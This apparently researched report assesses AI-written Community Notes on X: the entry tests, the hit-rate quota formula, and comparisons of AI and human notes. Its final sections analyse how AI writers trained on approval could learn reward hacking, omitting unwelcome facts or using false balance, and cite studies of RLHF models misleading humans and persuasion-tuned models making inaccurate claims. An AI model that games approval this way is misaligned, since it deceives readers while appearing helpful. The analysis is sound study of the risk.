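Training would push the model towards the narrower note. That note may well be the better correction, since it addresses the post's evidence. But its readers do not learn that large trials found the vaccine safe, and the reward would be the same even if that fact were essential.

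Li and colleagues expected that maximising the score alone would produce safe, bland notes. They suggested also rewarding new styles and lines of research, and raised the possibility of training models to verify sources automatically. They warned that notes could be persuasive but inaccurate, yet their basic reward has no separate term for accuracy.

CN Grok may be a working version of this idea, but Miller and colleagues do not specify its reward or training algorithm, so it is unclear how closely the model follows the proposal.

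### X's entry tests

Anyone can build an AI note writer by registering for X's interface with an account that has a verified email address and phone number and isn't already a contributor. Before its notes can reach raters, the writer must pass three automated tests on its 50 most recent notes:

- At least 95% of the notes must have links that load, so at most two notes can fail.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse, so at most one can fail.
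- At least 15 notes must have a ClaimOpinion score above the bottom fifth of approved notes, and no more than 15 may score below the bottom 5% of approved notes.

The three tests keep out spam and broken programs, but a writer could pass them with 50 false notes if the notes were polite, relevant and linked to pages that load. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published notes, 15 passed but did not publish, 13 never submitted 50 notes, and only 5 failed on ClaimOpinion.

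AI writers can submit only notes that classify a post as misleading, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of notes from September 2025 to March 2026. A writer can decline to write a note, but it earns no credit for correctly leaving a post alone, beyond avoiding a failure.

### The hit rate and the quota

Once a writer can publish, X sets its daily limit according to its hit rate:

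$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{\text{approved}-\text{rated not helpful}}{\text{approved}+\text{rated not helpful}+\text{no verdict}}$$

X calculates this over the writer's last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher result. The 14-day version leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, so as not to punish writers for working on posts that few people see. With $h$ as the hit rate, the limit is

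$$L(h)=\begin{cases}300h & h<0.05\\15+700(h-0.05) & 0.05\le h<0.10\\50+3000(h-0.10) & 0.10\le h<0.15\\200+6000(h-0.15) & 0.15\le h<0.20\\500 & h\ge 0.20\end{cases}$$

If a writer's hit rate is below 5%, X uses the rate over its last 20 notes instead when that is higher, so the writer can recover quickly. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Each extra percentage point raises the daily limit by seven notes between 5% and 10%, and by 60 between 15% and 20%.

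An accurate note that never gets a verdict adds nothing to the numerator of a writer's hit rate but still counts in the denominator. Suppose 20 of a writer's last 100 notes were approved and the other 80 got no verdict. The writer can publish up to 500 notes a day. If five of the approved notes had instead been accurate notes on Gaza that split the raters and got no verdict, its hit rate would be 15% and its limit would be 200 notes a day, assuming its 14-day hit rate was no higher.

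X also limits how many notes a writer can publish each day. New writers may publish ten a day until they have submitted 20. After that, the limit can't exceed five times the writer's daily average over the past month, though the ordinary formula never sets it below five. The limit falls to five notes a day if three of the last five verdicts were "not helpful", and to two if eight of the last ten were.

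Bad luck alone would seldom put the average AI writer under the restriction. R Street Institute found that about 11% of verdicts on AI notes were "not helpful". At that rate, if verdicts are independent, three or more of the last five would be negative only about 1% of the time. A writer with equal numbers of positive and negative verdicts would be under the restriction half the time.

The hit rate also determines which posts a writer can see.

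| Feed | Posts per day | Median age of post | Users' signal | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | Several note requests | Entry tests |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | Several note requests, less demand | 100 notes written, hit rate of at least 5%, at most 10% rated not helpful |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | One note request | Same as Large |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | One indirect sign, such as asking Grok whether the post is true | Same as Large, plus 100 more approvals than rejections in 90 days |

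A writer with a low hit rate therefore gets fewer posts and gets them later, usually after half of the reposting is over.

### What a specialist could publish

R Street Institute's approval rates give a rough idea of how much a writer's choice of topic could affect its quota. The next table shows the result of subtracting 2.3 percentage points, the overall share of AI notes rated not helpful, from each approval rate and applying X's formula.

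| Topic | Approval rate | Estimated hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Approved notes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War and conflict | 13.2% | 10.9% | 77 | 10 |
| Politics | 15.8% | 13.5% | 155 | 24 |
| Celebrities and entertainment | 22.2% | 19.9% | 494 | 110 |

Notes from a writer that specializes in celebrities are approved 1.4 times as often as notes from one that specializes in politics. The first writer could also publish 3.2 times as many notes, so it could get 4.5 times as many approved.

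These figures are based on the assumption that raters reject the same share of notes on every topic, though they probably reject a larger share of political notes. The figures also depend on each specialist being an average AI writer that has enough suitable posts and has already reached its limit. R Street Institute sorted notes by keyword, and one note could belong to several topics.

The table's most important simplification is that it counts every note, while X's 14-day rate leaves out those with no verdict and fewer than ten ratings. If about 40% of the politics specialist's notes without a verdict were left out for this reason, its hit rate would rise to 20% and it could publish 500 notes a day. That share is plausible, because Miller and colleagues found that 54% of all notes labelled "Needs More Ratings" had fewer than ten. The two specialists would then have the same quota and differ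 only in approvals, 79 a day for politics and 111 for celebrities.

So the quota may not be an obstacle for an average AI writer covering politics. But the keyword category is broad and probably includes easy cases, such as a fake photograph of a politician. A writer that covers only election rumours is in a much worse position.

### DiResta's election bot

Renée DiResta, who had earlier traced the failed notes on the Los Angeles ballot count, built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterms. She described it that October in her newsletter, Agents of Influence. The system looks for note requests about American elections, and several models select posts, draft notes and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before submission.

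Finding evidence was the first difficulty. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and officials often explain incidents in Facebook or X posts that the bot may not be able to retrieve. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere. As a result, some true corrections are never written or reach raters late.

Accurate, neutral notes also failed to win approval. One of the bot's notes addressed a false story that the Texas Democrat James Talarico had been in a mental institution, and it received five ratings. Contributors and AI writers had proposed more than 100 notes on the most prominent posts about this story, and about 2% had been approved when DiResta checked.

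A writer with a hit rate of 2% could publish six notes a day and access only the small feed. DiResta's bot began writing about health as well, to increase its output. Raters approved its notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, but reacted very badly to notes explaining that studies show COVID-19 vaccines are safe or that ivermectin does not cure cancer.

One bot's results are weak evidence, and another bot might have written better notes. But the results are consistent with the low approval rates for notes on elections and vaccines across the platform.

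Adding easy topics can let a bot write more notes about elections, because a higher overall hit rate raises its daily limit. Suppose election notes have a hit rate of 2% and easy health notes have one of 20%. A bot that writes only about elections can publish six notes a day. If half of its notes are about health, its overall hit rate is 11% and its limit is 80 notes a day, 40 of which can be about elections. It would probably also qualify for the larger and faster feeds.

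However, this works only if the builder wants to use the extra quota on notes that will mostly fail. Those notes cost money to produce and lower the hit rate. Mahadevan keeps the Poynter bot on political misinformation despite expecting a low helpfulness rating. A builder who wants as many approved notes as possible would avoid elections.

The reward affects how a note corrects a post as well as which post it corrects. DiResta hoped to explain how election rumours work. If people cited a local case of mail theft as proof of a rigged election, her bot could add what two think tanks, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Brennan Center, had found about voter fraud in general. Raters often rejected notes that went beyond the specific claim. A system trained on their votes would learn to leave that context out.

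### Accurate notes on the easiest subjects

Optimising for approval can change what readers learn even if the writer never makes a mistake. Andreou and Sirivianos found approval rates of 27.2% for notes on scams and 7.4% for notes on elections. At those rates, a perfectly accurate writer that can publish 100 notes a day on the two topics would get the most approvals by writing only about scams, and readers would learn nothing from it about elections.

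| Daily output | Approved scam notes | Approved election notes | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on scams, 50 on elections | 13.6 | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| 100 on scams | 27.2 | 0 | 27.2 |

Dropping elections as a topic raises the number of approved notes by 57%. Precision is 100% in both cases, but readers no longer see this writer's corrections of election rumours.

There is a good argument for letting a writer make that choice. Raters are volunteers, and rating notes that never appear leaves them less time for notes that would. The Community Writer produced 52% of approved notes using 22% of all ratings. Users' requests also determine which posts reach AI writers, and human contributors can still write about any post. Readers lose nothing when a writer skips a correction that raters would reject anyway.

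This argument is weaker when the prediction is wrong. If a model predicts that notes on a topic will fail, it will write fewer of them and may never get evidence that a better source or a different explanation would have worked. The Notable Post Model learns from approved notes by any writer, so successful human notes can correct its predictions, but only if people keep writing about the subjects that the AI writers skip.

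The choices of a few builders already matter a great deal. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and that their topics and languages reflected how their operators had set them up. The Community Writer uses several accounts, so some of the eight probably belonged to X's own team. Finding out which subjects these accounts avoided would require a list of misleading posts chosen without regard to whether a note was likely to succeed, because grading the accounts' approved notes for accuracy would not reveal those gaps.

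## How do AI-written notes compare with human ones?

Raters on X like AI-written notes about as much as human ones, and perhaps slightly more when both address the same post. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. None of the field studies graded accuracy separately from approval, and the offline tests that graded it separately gave the AI help that human writers lacked.

### Notes on the same posts

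Li and Bakker ran their AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026, and it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts, and the researchers compared the two sets using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. They classified raters as left if their viewpoint factor in the bridging algorithm was below −0.15 and right if it was above 0.15.

| Raters | AI notes, "helpful" | Human notes, "helpful" | AI notes, "not helpful" | Human notes, "not helpful" |
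|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

These averages do not allow for the fact that some raters are more generous than others. Li and Bakker therefore also fitted a model to the individual ratings, with "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. In that model, the advantage of an AI note with a rater whose viewpoint factor is $f$ is

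$$0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$$

Raters at the centre and left-leaning raters at −0.5 score AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, but for right-leaning raters at 0.5 the advantage is only 0.01. The model predicts a preference for human notes among raters further left than about −1.0 or further right than about 0.55. Replacing the curve with three groups of raters also gives an advantage of only about 0.01 on the right. The evidence that AI notes do better is therefore good among left-leaning and centrist raters but weak among right-leaning ones.

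The middle term of the formula also places AI notes slightly further left on the algorithm's axis than human notes, by roughly 0.09, which is small compared with the display limit of 0.5. Sourcing may be one reason, since 7.7% of AI notes cited Reuters and 4.2% cited the BBC, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% of human notes. Human writers cited other X posts far more often than AI writers did.

Direct comparisons show a smaller difference. Some raters judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post, which gave 21,978 pairs of ratings. Raters gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of these pairs, rated the AI note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in 13.2%. Li and Bakker also recalculated helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

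Even that advantage is doubtful when the scores come from all raters. The AI note had the higher score in 52.3% of pairs on the same post, but in only 46.4% when every post counted equally. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%. X also labels AI-written notes, so the ratings may partly reflect how raters feel about AI.

### Why the approval rates conflict

The raw approval rates point in opposite directions.

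| Study | Notes compared | AI notes approved | Human notes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer and human notes on the same posts | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* | All notes from about February to May 2026, with joint notes counted separately | 14.1% | 9.0% |

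Timing explains much of the first result. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes.

Li and Bakker attribute AI notes' lower approval rate to the algorithm's penalty for notes with few ratings, but that penalty lowers a score by only 1.5% at ten ratings. The practical minimum of ten ratings probably matters more. Every approved note in their data had at least ten, and 86.0% of human notes reached that number, compared with 69.8% of AI notes. Among notes with at least ten ratings, raters approved 18.7% of the AI ones and 20.9% of the human ones. If AI notes had reached ten ratings as often as human notes did, with the same 18.7% approved, their overall approval rate would have been 16.1%, closing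 about three fifths of the gap.

The gap disappears among notes with at least 30 ratings, where 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes won approval. But approval itself brings a note more ratings, so it is more reliable to compare notes submitted within an hour of each other on the same post. Raters approved similar shares of these notes, 21.6% of 190 AI notes and 22.8% of 215 human notes.

The choice of posts probably explains most of R Street Institute's result. Human notes on the posts that Li and Bakker's AI chose had an approval rate of 18.02%, twice the rate for human notes in general and almost exactly the rate R Street Institute found for AI notes. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have asked about, which many people see, while human contributors write about whatever they like, including posts that hardly anyone will see. The periods and writers differ, so the match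 is partly luck, but a difference in posts could account for the whole gap between AI and human approval rates.

A smaller difference is that AI writers can only submit notes that call a post misleading, while 17.6% of human notes say the post is not misleading. Even if none of those human notes won approval, the approval rate for the remaining human notes would be only 10.8%, compared with 8.9% for all human notes.

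The R Street Institute prefers a different signal of quality, the share of notes rated helpful among those that get a verdict. This was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. But it leaves out the large majority of notes, which never get a verdict. A writer can also raise its share by deleting notes with poor early ratings, as the Community Writer now does.

The think tank then used this measure to predict that 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would be approved if enough people rated them. That prediction is far too optimistic. In Li and Bakker's data, only 29.4% of AI notes with at least 50 ratings were approved, because most notes get no verdict even when many people rate them.

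The Community Writer's results in June 2026 have the same comparison problem. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of approved ones, so its notes were approved about 1.6 times as often as everyone else's. It received 22% of the ratings, which gave it almost four times as many approved notes per rating as everyone else. Miller and colleagues designed it to achieve this by predicting which posts and drafts would succeed and withdrawing notes that were failing. The results show that this selection works, but they show much less about how its notes would compare with human notes on the same posts.

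### Notes that nobody needed

When raters reject an AI note, their most common complaint is that the post did not need one. R Street Institute found this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Li and Bakker found a similar gap among ratings that were less than fully favourable. Raters complained less often about opinion or argumentative language in AI notes than in human ones.

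Many of the unnecessary notes are true. In one of R Street Institute's examples, an AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Another accurately placed a public figure at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Li and Bakker's AI also tended to take satire and personal opinions literally, despite instructions to look for signs of humour in the replies.

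The examples suggest that a "not needed" tag often means the AI misjudged the post, although some raters surely use the tag to protect posts they agree with.

Li and Bakker's AI also declined to write notes on some posts that later received approved human ones. Human contributors wrote notes on 38.6% of the posts the AI had judged not to need one, and 7.8% of those posts received an approved human note. Among the posts the AI had declined for lack of evidence, 12.2% received an approved human note. People wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts in this second group, presumably because many of them knew the answer or where to look for it.

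### Notes written by Grok and people together

X's joint notes were meant to combine the strengths of AI and human writers. Grok drafts one after a contributor with a good record flags a post. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to sort contributors' suggestions by purpose and Grok to judge whether the next version adopted them.

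The most common suggestions challenged the note's claims (40.1%). Another 21.4% concerned the rules of Community Notes, usually whether the post needed a note, and 15.7% asked for more context. Grok adopted 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of suggestions about wording or format. It adopted only 1.2% of personal or moral judgments and 4% of objections to using AI. Almost half of all suggestions contained nothing checkable.

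The final versions scored higher for helpfulness than the first drafts, although scores often fell from one version to the next. Among 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion, those that took up a challenge to the note's claims gained 0.085 more than those that did not, a substantial amount when a note needs a score of 0.40. The equivalent difference for suggestions about wording or format was nearly as large, at 0.081. Whether the suggestions contained checkable details made no significant difference.

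Challenging a false claim may well make a note more accurate. In the case of the Los Angeles ballot count, later versions corrected Grok's misleading first draft. Changing a note's format does not make it more accurate, yet the score rose about as much after format changes as after challenges, so a rising score is poor evidence that people were correcting the AI's facts.

Only 1.8% of joint notes won approval. Counting each version separately lowers that figure, but posts averaged fewer than two versions, too few to explain the gap with other notes. A shortage of raters probably matters more. The median joint note had five different raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each new version also starts without ratings, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back for the second.

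The people who took part were unusually active and more polarised than other raters. The score improved less when suggestions came from contributors with strong political leanings.

### Speed

AI writers can shorten the wait for a note, but so far they have not shortened the wait for ratings. R Street Institute found that the median time from submission to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, which was not a statistically significant difference. Posts that receive an approved note get half their reposts in an average of 6.25 hours, so even a note written within minutes would typically appear after much of the sharing was over.

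The wait for an AI draft has become much shorter. Li and Bakker's AI usually proposed notes after human writers did, but by June 2026 the Community Writer was often ahead of them. Excluding notes it later deleted, it was first on 60% of the posts where at least one other writer had also proposed a note. It beat other AI writers to 95% of the posts they had in common. Access to larger and faster lists of posts made this possible.

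These figures record only which note came first, so they do not show how much sooner readers saw a correction. The Community Writer's approved notes made up 52% of all approved notes and received 55% of the views, or about 13% more views per note than other writers' notes. Miller and colleagues attribute this to the Community Writer's speed, but it also favours popular posts, which would also increase views per note.

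### Coverage

The share of visible notes written by AI has grown quickly. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of visible notes each day in autumn 2025. Indicator put the share for eight accounts at 50.3% in May 2026, and the Community Writer alone exceeded that share in June.

X now shows many more notes as a result of AI writers. Miller and colleagues report that the number of approved notes per day rose by 86.0% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer, and late September 2026. Of the posts with an approved note in June 2026, 42% had proposed notes only from AI writers, 30% only from people, and 28% from both.

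Some of the 42% are surely posts that would otherwise have had no correction. Li and Bakker's AI had about 100 approved notes on posts where no person wrote one during the study. But Miller and colleagues suggest that contributors saw the AI note, found it good enough and decided not to write another. Where that happened, the AI note at least partly replaced a human one.

A rough calculation suggests that AI notes have replaced some human ones. Suppose X showed 100 notes a day before AI writers arrived and 186 afterwards. If the Community Writer's 52% share held until September, it wrote 97 of the 186, leaving 89 for everyone else, including other AI writers. Approved human notes would have fallen by at least 11%. This figure is uncertain because the 52% share and the 86% increase come from different months. People were still writing as many notes as before in early 2026, when R Street Institute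 counted between 54,000 and 70,000 human notes a month. They may therefore have lost approvals because AI notes reached posts first or took up raters' time.

Of the 10,600 posts with a joint note, 76.5% had no other note, but very few of the joint notes won approval.

AI writers look for posts where a note is likely to be approved, so more approved notes do not necessarily mean that a larger share of misleading posts gets corrected. NewsGuard found notes on only 6.9% of the false midterm claims it checked in October 2026, after AI had become the main source of approved notes.

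### Whether anyone graded accuracy

The field studies often describe their results as evidence of quality. The table shows what each one measured and whether anyone judged the notes' accuracy independently of raters' approval. It also includes two offline tests, in which researchers generated notes without submitting them to X. Wu and colleagues ran one, and Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) reported the other in *GitSearch*.

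| Study | Main measure of a good note | Accuracy graded apart from approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | Ratings, helpfulness score and approval | No |
| R Street Institute | Approval, and the share of verdicts that were "helpful" | No |
| Miller and colleagues | Approval; "low quality" means rated not helpful or deleted by its writer | No |
| *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* | Helpfulness score | No |
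| Columbia Journalism Review | Verdicts of "helpful" | Only for individual examples |
| Wu and colleagues | Relevant sources, faithfulness to them and predicted helpfulness | Yes, by GPT-4.1 |
| Singh and colleagues | Factuality, completeness and helpfulness | Yes, by human evaluators |

Among the field studies, Li and Bakker came closest to measuring accuracy. Raters who were not fully satisfied with a note could tick "Incorrect", and they did so in 24.0% of cases for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes on the same posts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since fewer people were dissatisfied with AI notes, the share of all raters who called a note incorrect was probably lower for AI notes than for human ones. But these ratings come from the same people whose votes decide approval, and someone who dislikes a true note can also tick "Incorrect".

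The researchers also used Media Bias/Fact Check, a directory that grades news outlets, to rate the websites each note cited. AI notes cited outlets with better records for factual reporting, averaging 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.21 for human notes. The directory covered only 57.9% of the links in AI notes and 38.4% of those in human notes. Of the links it did not cover, 29.0% in AI notes and 41.6% in human notes led to social media sites. Some of these may be the best sources available, such as the original X post for a note about an old video. A high rating also doesn't guarantee that a note is accurate, because its writer can misreport a reliable outlet such as Reuters.

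Some AI notes contain factual errors. In October 2025, an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle claimed that new television footage of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the note never won approval, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. Another AI note said that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, apparently because the model lacked information about his second term. Raters kept that note hidden too.

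Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, reports that by mid-November Zesty had published 1,143 notes, more than twice as many as any other contributor, and that raters had found 174 of them helpful. We can learn little about Zesty's error rate from a few embarrassing mistakes among more than a thousand notes, and nobody has checked a random sample of human notes from the same months for comparison.

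Miller and colleagues cite the finding that 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were accurate, but those notes predate the Community Writer, so the finding doesn't tell us how accurate the Community Writer's notes are.

### Offline tests

Wu and colleagues asked 15 language models to write notes on the 1,268 health posts in their test set and graded them against the original human notes. In one version of the test, the models used the links the human writer had found. In the other, they searched for their own sources, excluding anything published after the human note. As before, a note counted as correct if GPT-4.1 judged it faithful to its sources.

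Wu and colleagues found that the models' notes were more accurate and better supported than the human ones in both versions. OpenAI's o3 did best overall. The leading commercial models did better with their own sources than with the human writers' links, which suggests they could also do the research.

The comparison was easier for the models than it sounds. Raters had rejected half of the human notes, and only about 60% of all the human notes passed the tests for relevance and correctness. GPT-4.1 checked the notes against short passages, so a human note could fail for using a fact from elsewhere on the page. The models wrote from passages picked in the same way, so their notes could hardly fail for that reason. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models being compared.

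The result may still be right despite these problems, because language models are good at summarising a page without distorting it, and a human contributor in a hurry may not be. But faithfulness to a short passage is a narrow kind of accuracy, and the models' advantage would probably shrink if the graders read the full sources.

Singh and colleagues set a harder standard by using only posts with an approved human note. Their system, GitSearch, lists what is unclear or missing in a post, searches for information on those points and writes a note. They tested it on 488 posts about American politics from May to September 2025. Human evaluators preferred GitSearch's notes to the approved human ones in 69% of comparisons. They rated GitSearch's notes 3.87 out of 5 for helpfulness and the human notes 3.36.

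The evaluators also graded factuality, including whether the claims were correct and whether the sources directly supported them. The AI notes won mainly because they gave more of the necessary context, so the 69% does not measure how often they were more accurate. According to Miller and colleagues, only two people did the human evaluation.

For 265 of the 488 posts, GitSearch could also read unapproved human notes before it started searching, and those notes often showed what was in dispute. The human writers had to work soon after a post appeared, while GitSearch may have found articles that came out later.

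GPT-5.2 produced a second set of grades in the same study, without web access and using the approved human note as its reference. If the human note contained an error, an AI note that repeated the error would match the reference, while one that corrected it might lose marks.

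## Could an AI writer learn to satisfy both sides at the expense of truth?

An AI writer could learn to satisfy both sides at the expense of truth without anyone intending it, because training on approval rewards whatever raters like. It would probably be more likely to leave out a fact that one side dislikes than to invent one, so a note could omit something important even though every sentence in it is true. Experiments on related tasks show that training for approval can damage honesty, sometimes slightly and sometimes severely. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would train a note writer on approval from both sides and grade its accuracy separately.

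In the 2025 paper that proposed training AI writers on predicted helpfulness scores, Li and colleagues also described the risk of "helpfulness hacking". If approval and accuracy are not perfectly correlated, a model that maximises approval may become very good at writing persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong, and these notes may pass the threshold because they are polished. The researchers thought more capable models could make this worse, since such models can assemble what looks like solid evidence for nearly any claim.

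### Four ways to mislead both sides

Suppose a post claims that a state mailed 50,000 ballots to dead people and that those ballots decided the race for governor. The state actually mailed 3,000 such ballots, only 12 came back, and the winner's margin was 90,000 votes. An AI writer could mislead readers about this in at least four ways.

| Form | Example note | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False claim with a convincing source | The state's audit found that no ballots went to dead people (with a link to the real audit) | The audit found 3,000 |
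| Omission of the decisive fact | The state has audited the ballots it mailed to dead people and removed their names from its list | Readers do not learn that only 12 came back |
| Narrow correction | The state mailed 3,000 ballots to dead people, not 50,000 | The claim about the result still stands |
| False balance | Officials say the ballots did not change the result, but critics disagree | The numbers settle the matter |

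Only the note about the audit's findings contains a false statement, so a sentence-by-sentence check would find nothing to correct in the other three, even though they all leave readers free to believe the post. Those three may also do better with raters, because people who think the election was stolen can accept any of them and people who think it was fair may see no error to object to.

Every note leaves something out. X limits notes to 280 characters, counting each link as one character (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025, *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*). An omission is misleading if the missing fact would change a reasonable reader's view of the post's main claim. Grok's early draft on the Los Angeles ballot count left out such a fact.

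Builders and raters have some protection against this. Li and Bakker told their model to focus on a post's main claims and ignore trivial errors. That instruction applied when the model decided whether a post needed a note, so the note it then drafted could still focus on a smaller point. On X, raters can tick a tag for notes that miss key points, so some omissions should lower a writer's approval.

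### Choosing the best of 100 drafts

An imperfect correlation between approval and accuracy is not enough to make the worry come true. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts about a post, and both approval and accuracy follow a bell curve across the drafts, with a correlation of 0.5. If $H$ is a draft's approval and $A$ its accuracy, both in standard deviations from the average draft, then

$$A = 0.5\,H + \sqrt{1-0.5^2}\;\varepsilon$$

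Here $\varepsilon$ is the part of accuracy unrelated to approval. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the draft with the most approval doesn't affect the average of $\varepsilon$, which stays at zero. The chosen draft's expected accuracy is therefore about $0.5 \times 2.5 = 1.25$ standard deviations above the mean.

Choosing a draft only for its approval has therefore made the note more accurate. The chosen draft would be more accurate than the average draft about 92% of the time. The expected gain in accuracy grows slowly with the number of drafts, from 0.77 with ten drafts to 1.62 with 1,000.

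Choosing directly for accuracy would have raised accuracy more, by 2.5. A system like Supernotes also has to work with predicted approval rather than real votes. If predicted and real approval have a correlation of 0.6, and the prediction errors are unrelated to accuracy, the accuracy gain from choosing among 100 drafts falls to 0.75.

### Leaving out the unwelcome fact

Now suppose the model has only two drafts about the dead voters' ballots. The blunt one says that 12 ballots came back and that the winner led by 90,000 votes. The other is the omission draft from the table above. Green raters think the election was fair, orange raters think it was stolen, and the baseline is 0.2, as in the earlier examples.

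| Draft | Green average | Orange average | Midpoint | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and complete | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Omits the decisive fact | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The blunt note scores below the 0.40 threshold, while the omission passes it. A system that picks the higher score will always choose the omission.

Training can also turn a rare habit into a common one. Imagine that 10% of a model's drafts omit the decisive fact. In each round of training, the developers take two drafts per post, keep the one with the higher score, and train the model to write like the drafts they kept. If the omission always wins, the share of drafts with an omission, $p$, changes to

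$$p' = 1-(1-p)^2$$

In this example, the share of notes with omissions rises from 10% to 19%, then to 34%, 57%, 81% and 97% after five rounds. Real training is messier, but the omissions spread here without anyone asking for them or noticing them.

Selecting among drafts can have the same effect, even without any training. If just 5% of drafts leave out the decisive fact, a batch of 100 will contain at least one such draft 99.4% of the time, and the system will pick one.

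The two examples differ in how approval and accuracy relate among drafts about the same post. Among the 100 drafts, those that raters like tend to be more accurate, but with the two ballot notes, the fact that makes the blunt draft accurate also lowers its approval. If the correlation among the 100 drafts were −0.3 instead of 0.5, choosing the most approved draft would lower expected accuracy by 0.75 standard deviations.

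Evidence about notes in general doesn't show which case applies. Wu and colleagues found that approved health notes passed their source tests more often than rejected ones, but the approved and rejected notes were about different posts. Raters could approve accurate notes more often overall and still prefer the less complete of two drafts about an election.

On most posts, such as those about scams, the helpful case is probably more realistic. The risk is greatest on topics such as elections and vaccines, which AI writers already have a reason to avoid.

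The correlation can also change as training continues. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern when developers train a language model against a learned prediction of human preferences. The answers improve at first, but then the model starts to exploit flaws in the prediction, and its answers become repetitive or overcautious. A correlation measured on ordinary drafts may therefore overstate the correlation in drafts from a heavily trained model.

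### When raters notice

The note that omits the fact scores higher than the blunt note only if few raters notice the omission. If everyone who notices votes "not helpful" and the rest still average 0.7, the advantage disappears once about 21% of raters in each camp notice.

Orange raters may be glad that the fact is missing, though. If only green raters mark the note down for the omission, about 43% of them have to notice it before the blunt note scores higher. Green raters have a motive to look for the missing fact because it supports their side, but an omission, unlike an error, isn't visible in the text, so they must already know the fact or find it themselves.

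*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether people with limited time approve it, and an automatic prediction of their approval, which developers use in training. A model can score well on the prediction with answers that people would not approve, or win people's approval with answers that are wrong.

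Real votes on X help to correct errors in a simulated jury. If an AI writer discovers a phrase that the jury overrates, actual raters will reject its notes, and the builder can correct the prediction. But the votes don't correct errors that the raters make themselves. If raters keep missing an omission, the writer will only learn to repeat it from more of their votes.

### The same approval rate, very different precision

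In the earlier example, 800 of the 1,000 notes are accurate. If training raises the writer's overall approval rate from 10% to 15%, the improvement could come from accurate or inaccurate notes.

| Writer | Accurate notes approved | Inaccurate notes approved | Approval rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96 (12%) | 4 (2%) | 10% | 96% |
| Both kinds gain equally | 144 (18%) | 6 (3%) | 15% | 96% |
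| Only inaccurate notes gain | 96 (12%) | 54 (27%) | 15% | 64% |

A builder who tracks only the approval rate could not tell the last two writers apart. The final row is extreme because it requires inaccurate notes to win approval more than twice as often as accurate ones on every topic.

A smaller change, limited to contested topics, would still greatly reduce precision. Suppose 100 of the accurate notes are about such topics and 6 of them would have won approval. After training, the writer leaves the decisive fact out of all 100, which makes them inaccurate, and 20 win approval. Readers now see 90 accurate notes and 24 inaccurate ones, instead of 96 and 4. The approval rate has risen only from 10% to 11.4%, but precision has dropped from 96% to 79%.

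### Training for persuasion

An experiment on political persuasion used a method similar to choosing the best of 100 drafts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. With some models, the researchers generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive.

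For two open Llama models, this selection raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. If more persuasive replies had also tended to be more accurate, as in the example with 100 drafts, accuracy should have risen. Persuasiveness and accuracy were therefore probably slightly negatively correlated among the replies.

The combination of model, prompt and training that persuaded people most was also much less accurate than average. The researchers estimated that it made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is about six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

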